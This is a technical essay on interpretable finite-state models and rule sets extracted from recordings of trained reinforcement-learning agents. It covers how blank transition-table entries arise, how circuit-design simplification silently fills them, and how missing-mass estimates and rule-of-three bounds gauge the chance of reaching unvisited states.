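# Unvisited states in finite models extracted from learned policies

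## What an extracted model leaves blank

An extracted model is a finite description of how a trained agent behaves. It can be a state machine, a graph or a list of rules, and researchers build it from recordings of the agent at work. The agent usually runs on a neural network, and people can't read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as a procedure. They can more or less read the extracted model that way, but it covers only the situations that arose during recording, and every other entry starts out blank. The standard methods for simplifying such models come from electrical circuit design, where a blank usually means that either output is acceptable.

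### Policies, memory and machines

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes and remembers. A warehouse robot's policy might turn a sensor reading into "go" or "stop". A rollout is a record of one complete trial, listing the robot's sensor readings and actions at each step.

A policy needs memory when the current observation is not enough to choose an action, as when a robot has to act on a warning it passed a minute ago. A recurrent neural network stores this memory in a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers it carries from each step to the next. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) describes a network that condenses the observation into features fₜ, updates its memory by hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ), and picks the action from the memory, aₜ = π(hₜ).

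The networks they trained on Atari games carry 32 such numbers. If the computer stores each number in 32 bits, the memory can take at most 2¹⁰²⁴ values, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. That is still finite, and *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that a trained recurrent controller running at fixed precision already induces a finite-state machine. That machine is too large to write down, so extraction looks for a far smaller one that behaves the same way, or nearly the same way.

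Koul and colleagues extract a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has one output. For a policy, the output is the action. A turnstile, for example, has a "locked" state with the output "arm blocked" and an "open" state with the output "arm free". From either state, a coin leads to "open" and a push leads to "locked". A machine's transition table gives the next state for each pair of current state and input. The turnstile's table has four cells, all of them filled because the designer chose the next state for every pair.

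Nobody specifies a trained policy's transition table by hand. Koul and colleagues fill in the cells by running the network, after modifying it so that its memory and features take only discrete values. If p distinct memory values and q distinct feature values appear in the recording, the table has p rows and q columns, and it captures "the transitions seen in the data". Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, finds much the same pattern in older work on networks that recognise formal languages, where researchers group the memory vectors into clusters, fill a transition table from runs of the network, and then minimize the machine.

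### A robot with four states

For example, a robot's extracted model might have four states, with the action "go" in A, B and C and "stop" in D. The robot starts in A, and at each step it observes either x (an obstacle) or y (a clear path). In the first of two rollouts, it observes x and moves from A to D, then observes y and moves to C, then observes x and stays in C. In the second, it observes y and moves from A to B, then observes y again and stays in B.

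| Current state (action) | Next state after x (obstacle) | Next state after y (clear) |
|---|---|---|
| A (go) | D | B |
| B (go) | *blank* | B |
| C (go) | C | *blank* |
| D (stop) | *blank* | C |

Five of the eight cells have an entry, and (B,x), (C,y) and (D,x) are blank. The one to worry about is (B,x), where an obstacle appears after the robot has been driving along a clear path. The recordings contain an obstacle in A, which made the robot stop, and one in C, which did not, but none in B, so they don't show what the robot would do there.

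A completion is any way of filling all the blank cells. Each of the three blanks could hold any of four states, so this table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 completions, all of which reproduce both rollouts exactly. The robot drives on at the obstacle in B in 48 of them and stops in the other 16. These counts are not probabilities, because there is no reason to assume the completions are equally likely. There may also be more than 64 possibilities, since the real policy might respond to an obstacle in B by entering a fifth memory state that neither rollout reached.

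This is why a fidelity figure means little by itself. Fidelity is how often the extracted model and the policy choose the same action on a stated set of situations. If they agree on 95 situations out of 100, fidelity is 95 percent. On the five recorded steps, all 64 completions have 100 percent fidelity, although the robot hits something in some of them and not in others. Marzouk therefore wants extraction algorithms tested on a wider range of inputs than the extraction used. Matching rewards are even weaker evidence, because two policies can earn the same reward with different actions.

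### Why rollouts give only a partial function

A transition table built from rollouts is normally a partial function, which gives a value for some inputs and none for others. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013), by contrast, defines a policy graph so that "one and only one arc" must leave each node for each possible observation. A graph drawn from the robot's table breaks that rule at B, C and D.

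Longer recordings help only to a limited extent, because each step of a rollout fills at most one cell. One of the machines that Koul and colleagues extracted for Pong had 373 states and 372 observation symbols before simplification, or 138,756 cells. Filling them all would take at least that many steps even if no transition were repeated, and a competent player repeats many transitions.

Graph-shaped models have the same gaps, though they can be harder to see. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes situations by simple predicates and estimates from observation the probability of each action in each state and of each next state after an action. A state that the agent never visited supplies no data for either estimate. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (2023) turns a rollout into an empirical transition matrix over pairs of observation and memory,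 then drops the "unreachable" pairs before drawing the graph. A pair that the rollout happened to miss looks the same in this matrix as one that no rollout could reach. *StructRL* (2026) is more explicit about these gaps, although it builds its graph to help train an agent and not to explain one. The graph contains only transitions that the agent has made, and its controller is left undefined wherever no recorded action supports a choice.

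### What people want the model for

How much a blank matters depends on how the model is used, and it matters least for explanation. In the game Bowling, Koul and colleagues found that the policy ignores the screen and plays a fixed opening, then loops through a fixed sequence of actions, which is not obvious from watching it play. That finding describes the policy's behavior in the runs they recorded, so blank cells don't weaken it unless someone extends it beyond those runs.

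Formal verification requires more, namely a proof that the machine satisfies some property in every situation it can reach. Consider the property "the robot stops at the first obstacle it meets". Until that obstacle appears, the robot has observed only clear path, so it must be in A or in B. The cell (A,x) satisfies the property, so whether the machine does depends on (B,x). A model checker (a program that searches all of a machine's reachable states) will return a definite yes or no once the table is complete, but here the answer would depend on what someone chose to enter in the blank cell.

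One way to avoid this problem is to discard the network and run the extracted machine in its place. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent policy, extract a small controller from it, and compute the controller's exact performance in a known model of the environment. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, the networks scored about 0.61 in simulation and the extracted controllers had a verified value of about 0.58. This guarantee is the relevant one if the controller is what runs, but it does not automatically apply to the network. Similarly, the proofs in *Differentiable Exact Learning* cover the extracted discrete controllers and extend to the neural ones only under additional conditions.

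Researchers disagree about whether verification by extraction can work for large networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that earlier extraction methods are confined to small networks because they divide the memory space into pieces whose number grows exponentially with the memory's dimension. Hudák and colleagues avoid this growth by training a surrogate network with a user-set number of memory nodes, and often end up with three. They then run the surrogate on every node-observation pair, so their table has no blanks. But the surrogate learned from sampled trajectories, so its entry for any pair absent from them is an extrapolation.

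The remaining use of the model is to predict what the agent will do. For a recorded cell, this is a lookup. But the table is empty for situations nobody has observed yet, which is where a forecast would be most useful.

### Can't-happen, don't-care, don't-know

A blank in the robot's table could mean three quite different things, and only facts from outside the table can settle which.

The blank could be a can't-happen, an entry for a situation that cannot occur. For example, if the warehouse has a gate that clears away any obstacle the moment the robot stops, the robot never observes x in D. This is a claim about the warehouse, and it fails if the gate jams. Circuit designers face the same problem. Electrical noise or a bad power-up can put a circuit into a state that its design excluded, and in some circuits no sequence of inputs will then return it to an intended state.

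A don't-care is an entry whose value the designer can choose freely because no requirement depends on it. For example, an engineer might cut power to the motors as soon as the robot reaches C and then reports a clear path. The situation (C,y) occurs, and the policy still selects an action in it, but that action can't move the robot, so the model doesn't need to match it.

That reasoning doesn't apply to (B,x), because obstacles do appear after stretches of clear path and it matters whether the robot stops. Given the memory that B stands for and the reading of an obstacle, the network will compute either "go" or "stop", but nobody has seen which. An entry like this, where the policy has a definite but unobserved behavior, is a don't-know.

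When B stands for a cluster of memory vectors, some don't-knows may have no single definite entry. Marzouk points out that two vectors in the same cluster can lead to different clusters on the same input, and that a common remedy is to keep the most frequent transition. In such cases, observation could at best show "usually stop".

### Where the term comes from

The term "don't-care" comes from switching theory, the mathematics of relay and logic circuits. Karnaugh (1953), in *The Map Method for Synthesis of Combinational Logic Circuits*, uses it for inputs that place no restriction on the output, either because they never occur in practice or because the output then has no effect. He marks their squares with a d and calls them "at the disposal of the designer". *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956) also has d-entries, and designers usually choose their values to simplify the circuit.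 Other writers of the period called such inputs invalid, vacuous or forbidden combinations. The standard example, also used in the University of Washington's *Incompletely specified functions*, is a circuit that reads decimal digits in four bits. Four bits have sixteen patterns and the digits use ten, so the other six are don't-cares.

### A freedom in circuits, a prediction about agents

Circuit designers treat can't-happen cases as don't-care cases, with good reason. In *The Synthesis of Sequential Switching Circuits*, Huffman (1954) designs a circuit with two input wires and stipulates that only one may change at a time. His table has eight rows, each with a blank where both wires would change at once. Merging rows to shrink the table fills in the blanks, so the smaller table gives a next condition even for the changes he has forbidden. He notes that the circuit would behave that way "if"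 such a change occurred, but dismisses the concern because "the 'if' is an enormous one". The entries are harmless because the specification rules those changes out.

On the same pages, Huffman makes this conditional. If other input sequences might occur, the designer must also specify what the circuit does for those. Karnaugh's worked example translates digits from one relay code to another and has six unused inputs. He requires that no unused input operate exactly two of the five output relays, which would signal a digit, and that each operate at least one. After choosing values for the d-squares, he checks that these requirements are met, because the finished circuit will respond to an unused input in some way. *Sequential Synthesis*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, gives the general rule that an implementation has a unique next state and output for every combination of input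 and state, even where the specification left them open.

In circuit design, then, the designer fills in the blank before the device is built, and the device takes on whatever value the designer picks. With a trained policy, the network already exists, and its functions δ and π return an action for almost any memory and observation fed into them. Writing "D" into the cell (B,x) therefore doesn't change the robot. It is a prediction that the robot will stop, which can be false.

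When the extracted machine will replace the network, as with the controllers of Hudák and colleagues, the designer is again free to fill the blanks, because the machine is then the device. For a descriptive model, filling the blanks in whatever way makes the model smallest is a reasonable way to guess, since simple hypotheses often turn out right, but the guess still needs checking against the network. For the robot, this method doesn't give a single guess, because two equally small machines fit the rollouts, one that stops at the obstacle in B and one that drives on.

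## Extracting the model and measuring what was never visited

The robot's table has three blanks, which are easy to list, but a table extracted from a game-playing network can have more than a hundred thousand. It can also have gaps that don't show up as blank cells, because the situation never got a row or a column. The source of the gaps depends on how researchers build the table. Several later methods borrow from quantized bottleneck insertion, which Koul and colleagues introduced.

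### Turning memory into symbols

Koul and colleagues run a trained policy in its environment and save the observation, the features fₜ and the memory hₜ at every step. For the Atari games, each run follows the policy for a random number of steps, then switches to a version that picks its action at random 30 percent of the time. They found that the added variety made the next stage more robust.

That stage trains two autoencoders, one on the memory vectors and one on the features. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses a vector, and a decoder D, which reconstructs the vector from the compressed form. Here the compressed form is a string of positions that each hold −1, 0 or +1, so an input x comes out as

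b(x) = D(quantize(E(x))).

The usual activation function, tanh, is steepest at zero, so few of the encoder's outputs settle there. To get more outputs at 0, Koul and colleagues instead use φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat at that point (its slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0). Rounding to three levels would also block the training signal, since a small change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded value. During training they therefore pass the signal backward as if the rounding step weren't there.

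A string with B positions can form 3ᴮ codes. The Atari memory strings had 64 or 128 positions, which allows at least 3⁶⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁰ codes. The Pong runs produced fewer than 400 of them, and the table has no row for a code that never came up.

The opposite problem is harder to notice. The encoder returns a code for any vector, even one that looks nothing like its training data, so it can assign a new situation a code it has already used. The table then has an entry from a different situation where there should be a blank.

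### Inserting the codes and recording the table

Koul and colleagues then splice the autoencoders into the original network. One goes between the feature extractor and the recurrent unit, and the other on the loop that carries the memory from each step to the next. If the autoencoders reconstructed their inputs perfectly, the network would behave as before. In Pong it nearly did, scoring 20 where the original scored 21. In Breakout the score fell from 773 to between 25 and 85, depending on the length of the codes.

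Fine-tuning repairs some of this damage. Koul and colleagues train the modified network on the original rollouts to match the original network's action probabilities, which they found more stable than matching only the chosen action. The Pong score returned to 21, but the Breakout score recovered only to between 377 and 423. They traced the shortfall to rare states that the autoencoders reconstruct badly. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue, but the modified network doesn't press it, so the game times out.

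The missing button press appears in the table as a wrong entry, but it causes blanks further on. The table comes from running the modified network, so if that network never starts a second board, the table contains nothing from that board, even though the original policy does go on to play it.

Koul and colleagues run the modified network and save the previous memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action at each step. They use these records to build the table of p memory codes by q feature codes.

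Unlike clustering memory vectors, this design has the advantage that the same memory code and feature code always lead to the same next state, because the modified network computes its next memory code from those two alone. A blank cell therefore has exactly one correct value for the modified network. That value may not be correct for the original network, because fine-tuning makes the two networks behave more alike only in the situations in the rollouts.

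### What other methods do with an unseen input

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same three-level code to the memory only, since their observations already come from a finite list. They use simulated runs to fill in a table of memory updates, with one column for each pair of action and observation. Their grid navigation problems have 4 actions and 256 observations, so the table has 1,024 columns. They get the actions by querying the network directly at every combination of memory node and observation. The controller therefore always has an action for an unfamiliar observation, but it may have no recorded memory node to move to afterwards. Carr and colleagues state no default for that case.

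They do have a test for whether the network is guessing. It uses the entropy of the action distribution μ,

H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a),

where the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and 1 when all actions are equally likely. If the average over the decisions that led to a failed requirement is above a threshold (0.5 in their worked example), they conclude that the network is probably extrapolating from unseen inputs, and they collect more training data.

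This test doesn't detect unvisited situations very well. The same worked example has three training sequences that all begin with the observation "blue", followed by "up" in two and "down" in the other. A network trained on these gives "up" a probability of 0.67 at the start, for an entropy of about 0.92, although that situation occurs in every sequence. The test can also miss unvisited situations, because neural networks often make confident predictions on inputs far from their training data.

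In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, an earlier version of the work, Carr, Jansen and Topcu warn that adding memory nodes can make a controller rely on "extrapolated information" when the network needs more training. This fits the later experiments, where controllers with more memory nodes tended to make more arbitrary decisions than smaller ones when there were few training sequences. A controller with more nodes also has more rows to fill from the same number of recorded steps.

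Lexpop, the framework of Hudák and colleagues, offers two extraction methods. One of them, Alergia, learns a state machine from recorded sequences alone. It arranges the sequences in a tree, where two sequences share a branch as long as they agree, and then merges nodes whose recorded futures do not differ significantly by a χ² test. If an observation never followed a given node, the tree has no branch for it there, and Hudák and colleagues do not specify a default.

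Merging fills many of these gaps, however, because a merged node keeps the branches of every node that went into it. A statistical test seldom finds a difference when it has little data, so a node with only a couple of visits merges easily, and most of its entries then come from other nodes. In the robot's table, merging B with A would make the robot stop at the obstacle, and merging B with C would make it drive on. Alergia's guarantee of converging to the right machine assumes unlimited data and a network with an underlying finite machine.

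Lexpop's other method, the surrogate network described earlier, always gives a full table, but how much of the table rests on data varies a lot. Hudák and colleagues record 4,001 steps in each of 256 parallel environments, or 1,024,256 steps in total. Their drone problem has 889 observations and three memory nodes, which makes 2,667 observation-node pairs and an average of about 384 steps per pair. The evade problem has roughly 158,000 observations and about 474,000 pairs, so the average is only about two steps per pair. Real runs never spread their steps evenly, so a large share of the evade table is probably extrapolation.

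The evade controller still has a verified value of 0.84, close to the network's 0.85 in simulation, but these scores don't show which extrapolated entries agree with the network.

The recordings can include transitions from training, when the agent still acted differently from the finished policy. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build abstracted policy graphs, in which each node stands for a group of states that the agent treats alike. Their algorithm accepts any collection of transitions and discards those whose action the final policy would not choose in that state. The remaining transitions may include states that the finished agent seldom reaches by itself, so old training data can add some of the states missing from the extracted model with almost no extra work.

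The algorithm forms the groups by splitting on the features that most affect the policy's estimated future reward. The probability of an edge from one group to another is the share of observed transitions from the first that ended in the second, and an edge with no observed transitions gets probability zero. A zero could therefore mean that the move never happens or only that it wasn't observed.

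Topin and Veloso also tested how well their groups extend to states outside the sample. In an artificial production task with 32,768 states, they supplied transitions from only 10 percent of the non-terminal states. The graph correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a given state over 93 percent of the time, and 98.7 percent of the time when they supplied transitions from 80 percent of those states. These are good results, but an episode in that task is equally likely to start in any non-terminal state, so the omitted states resemble the sampled ones. The states a trained agent never visits are often ones it steers away from, and they may not resemble the visited states at all.

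### How full is the table?

The simplest measure of what is missing is occupancy, the share of cells that have an entry. The robot's table has entries in five of its eight cells, so its occupancy is 62.5 percent.

Koul and colleagues report how many states and symbols their machines have but not how many cells they filled. Every state that a run passes through has at least one recorded exit, so a rough lower bound is one filled cell per row. The table below is calculated from this bound and their state and symbol counts before minimization, for memory codes of 128 positions and feature codes of 100.

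| Game | States | Symbols | Cells | Filled by one exit per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 373 | 142,859 | 0.27% |
| Breakout | 1,583 | 1,514 | 2,396,662 | 0.07% |
| Space Invaders | 1,563 | 1,457 | 2,277,291 | 0.07% |
| Boxing | 2,499 | 2,482 | 6,202,518 | 0.04% |
| Bowling | 26 | 1 | 26 | 100% |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The true figures for the first four games are higher, but perhaps not by much. Each of these machines has almost as many symbols as states, as one would expect if the games went nearly the same way every time and almost every step produced both a new memory code and a new feature code. Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, which makes this more likely.

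The full tables for Bowling and Freeway can mislead because each has only one column. The feature encoder produced a single code throughout the recording, and if a different screen ever produced a second, the table would gain a whole column of blanks. The number of cells also depends on how finely the encoders divide their inputs, so occupancy isn't comparable between tables that use different codes.

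Occupancy also counts every cell equally. Many of Pong's blank cells may represent states that can't occur, such as a memory of the ball at one end of the screen combined with a picture of it at the other. A table could be 99 percent blank and still adequate if the agent never reaches the blank cells, whereas even one blank that it reaches every day could be dangerous.

### How often will the agent reach a blank?

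The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of everything the sample has not yet included. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists use such estimates to decide whether sequencing more genomes is likely to reveal new variants. For an extracted model, the corresponding quantity is the probability that a further step lands on a blank cell.

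The Good–Turing estimate is the number of items that came up exactly once, φ₁, divided by the sample size n:

estimated missing mass = φ₁ / n.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain in *Just Wing It* why counting these single occurrences works. Suppose we remove one step from the recording and treat it as the next step. Its cell is new to the remaining recording only if it occurred exactly once in the full recording. Doing this for every step and averaging gives φ₁/n.

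Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps and 120 cells appear in it exactly once. The estimate is then 120/10,000, so about 1.2 percent of further steps would land on a blank. If the steps were independent, a 200-step episode would avoid every blank with probability 0.988²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09, so about 91 percent of such episodes would reach at least one.

The formula needs a reasonable amount of data. All five of the robot's recorded steps fall on different cells, so φ₁/n is 5/5, and the formula predicts that every further step will land on a new cell. If every visited cell appears at least twice in the data, the estimate is zero, although the robot may still be able to reach unvisited cells.

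Very small probabilities are hard to estimate even with a lot of data. For independent samples, the typical absolute error of the estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but the ratio of the estimate to the truth can still be far from 1. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator of the missing mass can be consistent in this relative sense without assumptions about the distribution. Someone who needs to know whether an agent reaches a blank once in a thousand steps or once in a million can't rely on the formula alone.

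### Steps that depend on one another

An agent's steps are not independent. For example, a robot waiting at a charging dock gets the same observation hundreds of times in a row, and each repetition adds to the sample size n without reaching a new state.

Pananjady and colleagues analyse a simple "sticky" process that shows how much this matters. For example, suppose a table has 100,000 cells, and at each step the agent stays on its current cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise jumps to a uniformly random cell. In 10,000 steps it jumps about 1,000 times and visits about 995 different cells, leaving 99 percent of the table blank. But the agent sees a cell exactly once only if it jumps in and straight out again, which happens on about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of steps. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore about 1 percent, when the true value is 99 percent.

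The error also occurs with other numbers. Pananjady and colleagues show that if the agent jumps on at most a quarter of its steps and the number of cells is large compared with the number of steps, the expected missing mass is at least 75 percent while the expected estimate is at most 25 percent. The gap remains in a longer recording if the number of cells grows along with it.

When steps are dependent, the original question also becomes two questions with different answers. The sticky agent has a 99 percent chance of being on a blank cell at a randomly chosen moment in a later run, but only about a 10 percent chance at the next step of the present run, because it will probably stay where it is. With independent steps, these two probabilities would be the same.

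Each question has its own correction, and both leave out a window of neighbouring steps instead of a single step. To estimate the missing mass, Pananjady and colleagues remove a window on both sides of a step and check whether its cell appears anywhere in the remaining steps. To estimate the chance that the next step is new, *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) removes only the window after the step. It keeps the earlier steps because the real next step will also come right after steps already observed. With a window of 100 steps, the two-sided method gives about 99 percent for the sticky example and the one-sided method gives 10 percent, as they should.

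The window has to be long compared with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the process's state no longer depends much on where it started. The squared error of the corrected estimates is of the order of the mixing time divided by n, the number of recorded steps, and Nakul and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general for the next-step question. If an agent has a mixing time of 50 steps, then 10,000 steps give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The worst-case error is then of the order of √(1/200), or 7 percentage points, which is too large for an estimate of 1.2 percent to mean much.

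The mixing time of an agent in its environment is usually unknown. Pananjady and colleagues suggest choosing the window by comparing the first third of the recording with the last third, though they don't prove that this works. A similar comparison is useful for an extracted table, even without a formula. We can build the table from the first third and, without updating it, count how many steps in the last third land on a blank. The result will usually be somewhat too high for the full table, which has more entries, but the method doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

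The uncorrected formula's accuracy depends on the process. On a simulated sticky process that redraws its state half the time, a window of four steps left a constant error and a window of eight removed it. On the text of *A Tale of Two Cities*, all the window lengths that Pananjady and colleagues tried did about equally well, probably because a word seldom follows itself. The more an agent lingers in one place instead of moving through different situations, the more it will behave like the sticky process rather than the novel.

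### Counting whole episodes

The theory for dependent steps assumes one long run that has settled into a steady pattern, but most rollouts end and start again. If each episode starts independently of the others, counting episodes is simpler. The share of episodes that contain a cell found in no other episode estimates the chance that the next episode will reach an unvisited cell.

This can give a very different answer from the calculation that treated steps as independent. Suppose the 10,000 steps are 50 episodes of 200 steps, and every visited cell other than the 120 that came up once appeared in at least two episodes. If those 120 cells are spread over 45 episodes, the estimate is 90 percent, close to the earlier figure of 91 percent. But if a robot took a wrong turn in six episodes and visited 20 of these cells each time, the estimate is 6/50, or 12 percent.

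When a batch of new episodes reaches no blanks, the estimate is zero, and we need an upper limit. The rule of three gives one: if an event has not happened in n independent episodes, its probability per episode is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If the probability is p, all n episodes pass without the event with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

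Fifty clean episodes therefore bound the probability at about 6 percent, 300 at about 1 percent, and 3,000 at about 0.1 percent. The episodes must be recorded after the table is fixed, since the episodes that filled the table can't reach its blank entries. They must also be independent. Three hundred runs of a deterministic game from the same starting position may be one episode repeated 300 times, in which case the rule should use n = 1.

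The rule also applies to a single cell. If the robot completes 300 new episodes without meeting an obstacle in B, then (B,x) probably occurs in fewer than 1 percent of episodes. A fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a day could still meet that situation in up to 100 of them, and the rule does not show whether the robots would stop.

### When the situations change

All these estimates assume that future episodes come from the same process as the recorded ones. Suppose the warehouse manager moves the shelves, so that obstacles now often appear after a stretch of clear path and the cell (B,x) goes from rare to common. The limit of 3/n no longer applies, and recording more episodes in the old layout wouldn't help. The count has to start again with episodes from the new layout.

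Further training also changes the agent's policy, so the agent may visit different cells and act differently in cells that already have entries. If the agent acts at random 30 percent of the time during recording, a count of new cells gives an estimate for that noisy agent, which may enter blank cells that the normal agent avoids or miss ones that the normal agent reaches.

For one drone problem with 3,200 variants, Hudák and colleagues compared the network's performance on the variants used for training with the extracted controller's performance on the worst of all 3,200. The gap was very large when they picked the training variants at random. It shrank when they repeatedly added the variant on which the current controller did worst. The comparison doesn't separate extraction errors from weaknesses of the network itself, which might also do badly on the worst variant. Either way, a good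 score on randomly chosen variants was a poor guide to performance on the others.

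## Simplifying action rules with don't-cares

Researchers usually simplify the recorded table, because hardly anyone can read thousands of rows. Simplifying also fills in the blanks, often without any sign of it. This is easiest to see with a policy without memory, where the current state alone determines the action. The extracted model is then a set of rules such as "stop if there is an obstacle", and a blank is a missing action rather than a missing next state.

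### A robot with three features

Suppose a delivery robot's state has three yes-or-no features: o (there is an obstacle ahead), p (a person is near) and l (the robot is carrying a load). Three digits in that order describe a state, so 101 means an obstacle, no person and a load. In the recordings, the robot went at 000 and 001 and stopped at 110 and 111. Obstacles and people always appeared together. The robot never visited the other four states, so the recordings don't show whether it stops for obstacles, for people, or only for some combination of the two.

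To find a stopping rule, a minimizer first sorts the states into three sets. The on-set holds the states where the robot stopped, the off-set holds the states where it went, and the don't-care set holds everything else. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, use this standard definition, under which any input missing from the data is a don't-care. The minimizer therefore treats the four unvisited states as don't-cares, although the robot's action in them is unknown rather than unimportant.

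An implicant is a group of conditions joined by "and" that covers no state in the off-set. It is a prime implicant if dropping any one of its conditions would make it cover an off-set state. "Obstacle and person" is an implicant, but it isn't prime, because "obstacle" alone covers neither 000 nor 001. A minimal rule uses as few prime implicants as possible, joined by "or", to cover the whole on-set.

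### Quine–McCluskey step by step

The Quine–McCluskey procedure finds all the prime implicants and then chooses among them. Willard Quine published it in 1952, and Edward McCluskey extended it in 1956 in *Minimization of Boolean Functions*. According to *Logic Optimization 2*, a set of University of Arizona course slides, the procedure includes don't-cares when it searches for prime implicants, but the final rule doesn't have to cover them.

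The procedure starts by listing the on-set and the don't-care set together, grouped by the number of 1s. A "d" marks a don't-care.

| Number of 1s | States |
|---|---|
| One | 010 d, 100 d |
| Two | 011 d, 101 d, 110 |
| Three | 111 |

Two states that differ in a single digit merge into a pair, with a dash replacing that digit. Such states always differ by one in their number of 1s, so, as *Quine McCluskey Algorithm* explains, comparing neighbouring groups finds every merge. Here there are seven:

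- 010 and 011 give 01–
- 010 and 110 give –10
- 100 and 101 give 10–
- 100 and 110 give 1–0
- 011 and 111 give –11
- 101 and 111 give 1–1
- 110 and 111 give 11–

Two pairs then merge if their dashes line up and they differ in one digit. 1–0 and 1–1 give 1––, and so do 10– and 11–. –10 and –11 give –1–, and so do 01– and 11–. The two results can't merge further because their dashes don't line up. Every pair has gone into one of them, so the only prime implicants are 1–– ("obstacle") and –1– ("person").

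The last step is a chart with one column for each state in the on-set.

| Prime implicant | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|
| o (obstacle) | ✓ | ✓ |
| p (person) | ✓ | ✓ |

The rule must include any prime implicant that is the only one covering some column. Here, each prime implicant covers every column by itself, so neither is required. The procedure therefore ends with two minimal rules, "stop if obstacle" and "stop if person".

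Without the don't-cares, the procedure would have merged 110 and 111 into 11–, "stop if obstacle and person", and ended there. To shorten the rule to "stop if obstacle", it had to treat the robot as having also stopped at the don't-cares 100 and 101.

### Sixteen completions

Assigning "go" to all four unvisited states gives the minimal rule "stop if obstacle and person", and assigning "stop" to them gives "stop if obstacle or person". Both rules match the recordings perfectly, but they give opposite actions in every unvisited state.

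| Rule | Person only (010, 011) | Obstacle only (100, 101) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if obstacle | go | stop |
| Stop if person | stop | go |
| Stop if obstacle and person | go | go |
| Stop if obstacle or person | stop | stop |

Each of the four blanks can be "go" or "stop", so there are 2⁴ = 16 completions, all with 100 percent fidelity on the recorded states. Only the four rules in the table ignore the load. Under one of the other twelve, the robot might stop for an obstacle when empty but keep going when loaded. The load made no difference in the two situations the recordings cover, but it could still matter when an obstacle appears without a person.

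Ties like this also occur in larger problems. One University of Arizona exercise has four inputs, four states in the on-set and six don't-cares. Its two smallest answers are a′b′ + ac and b′d′ + cd, where a prime mark means "not" and a plus sign means "or". They give different outputs on four of the six don't-cares. If a program prints only one of them, the reader won't see this difference.

### One setting can change the rule

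Whether blanks count as don't-cares can depend on a setting. Espresso is a widely used program for simplifying tables too large for Quine–McCluskey, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A 1986 page in the manual for the design package OCTTOOLS describes several types of input file for Espresso. In the default type, fd, the file lists the on-set and the don't-cares, and Espresso assigns everything else to the off-set. In type fr, the file lists the on-set and the off-set, and Espresso treats everything else as a don't-care.

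Suppose someone enters the robot's four recorded states, with 1 for "stop" and 0 for "go". Under fd the result is "stop if obstacle and person", and under fr it is either "stop if obstacle" or "stop if person". With the same data, the robot drives on under fd when it meets an obstacle with nobody around, but under fr it may stop. Espresso's developers recommend supplying don't-cares whenever possible because the result is smaller, which is good advice for a circuit.

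Whether it is cautious to read blanks as off-set depends on which action the rule describes. A rule for when the robot goes comes out as "no obstacle and no person", so the robot stops in every unvisited state. If the rule instead describes when the robot stops, it comes out as "obstacle and person", and the robot goes in every unvisited state.

Reading blanks as don't-cares causes a different problem when someone minimizes each action's rule separately. The program might return "obstacle" as the rule for stopping and "no person" as the rule for going. The robot would then both stop and go at 100 and do neither at 010. Both rules agree with every recorded state, so checking them against the recordings wouldn't reveal the conflict.

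Espresso's method also shows how a tie gets broken. According to lecture slides from Seoul National University, its main steps are to compute the off-set, expand each term until it is prime, set aside the terms the rule can't do without, remove redundant terms, and shrink the remaining ones so that it can try again. Suppose it expands 110. If it drops the condition on o first, it can then drop the one on l but not the one on p, which leaves "person". If it drops the condition on p first, it ends with "obstacle". The order in which a program tries the features can therefore determine what people believe about the robot.

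### From states to sentences

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) applied this kind of minimization to robots. Their system answers questions about a controller in ordinary language. It collects the states that fit the question, finds a minimal Boolean expression that covers them, and puts the expression into a sentence template. They demonstrated it on controllers built from conditional logic, tables of learned values, and deep reinforcement learning. One of their aims was to help non-experts find faults.

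The meaning of the sentences depends on how the method treats states that the robot never visited. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give pseudocode for a baseline they adapted from Hayes and Shah. It builds two lists from states visited while the trained policy was running: target states, where the agents take the action in question, and non-target states, where they don't. It then passes these lists to Quine–McCluskey as the ones and the zeros, respectively.

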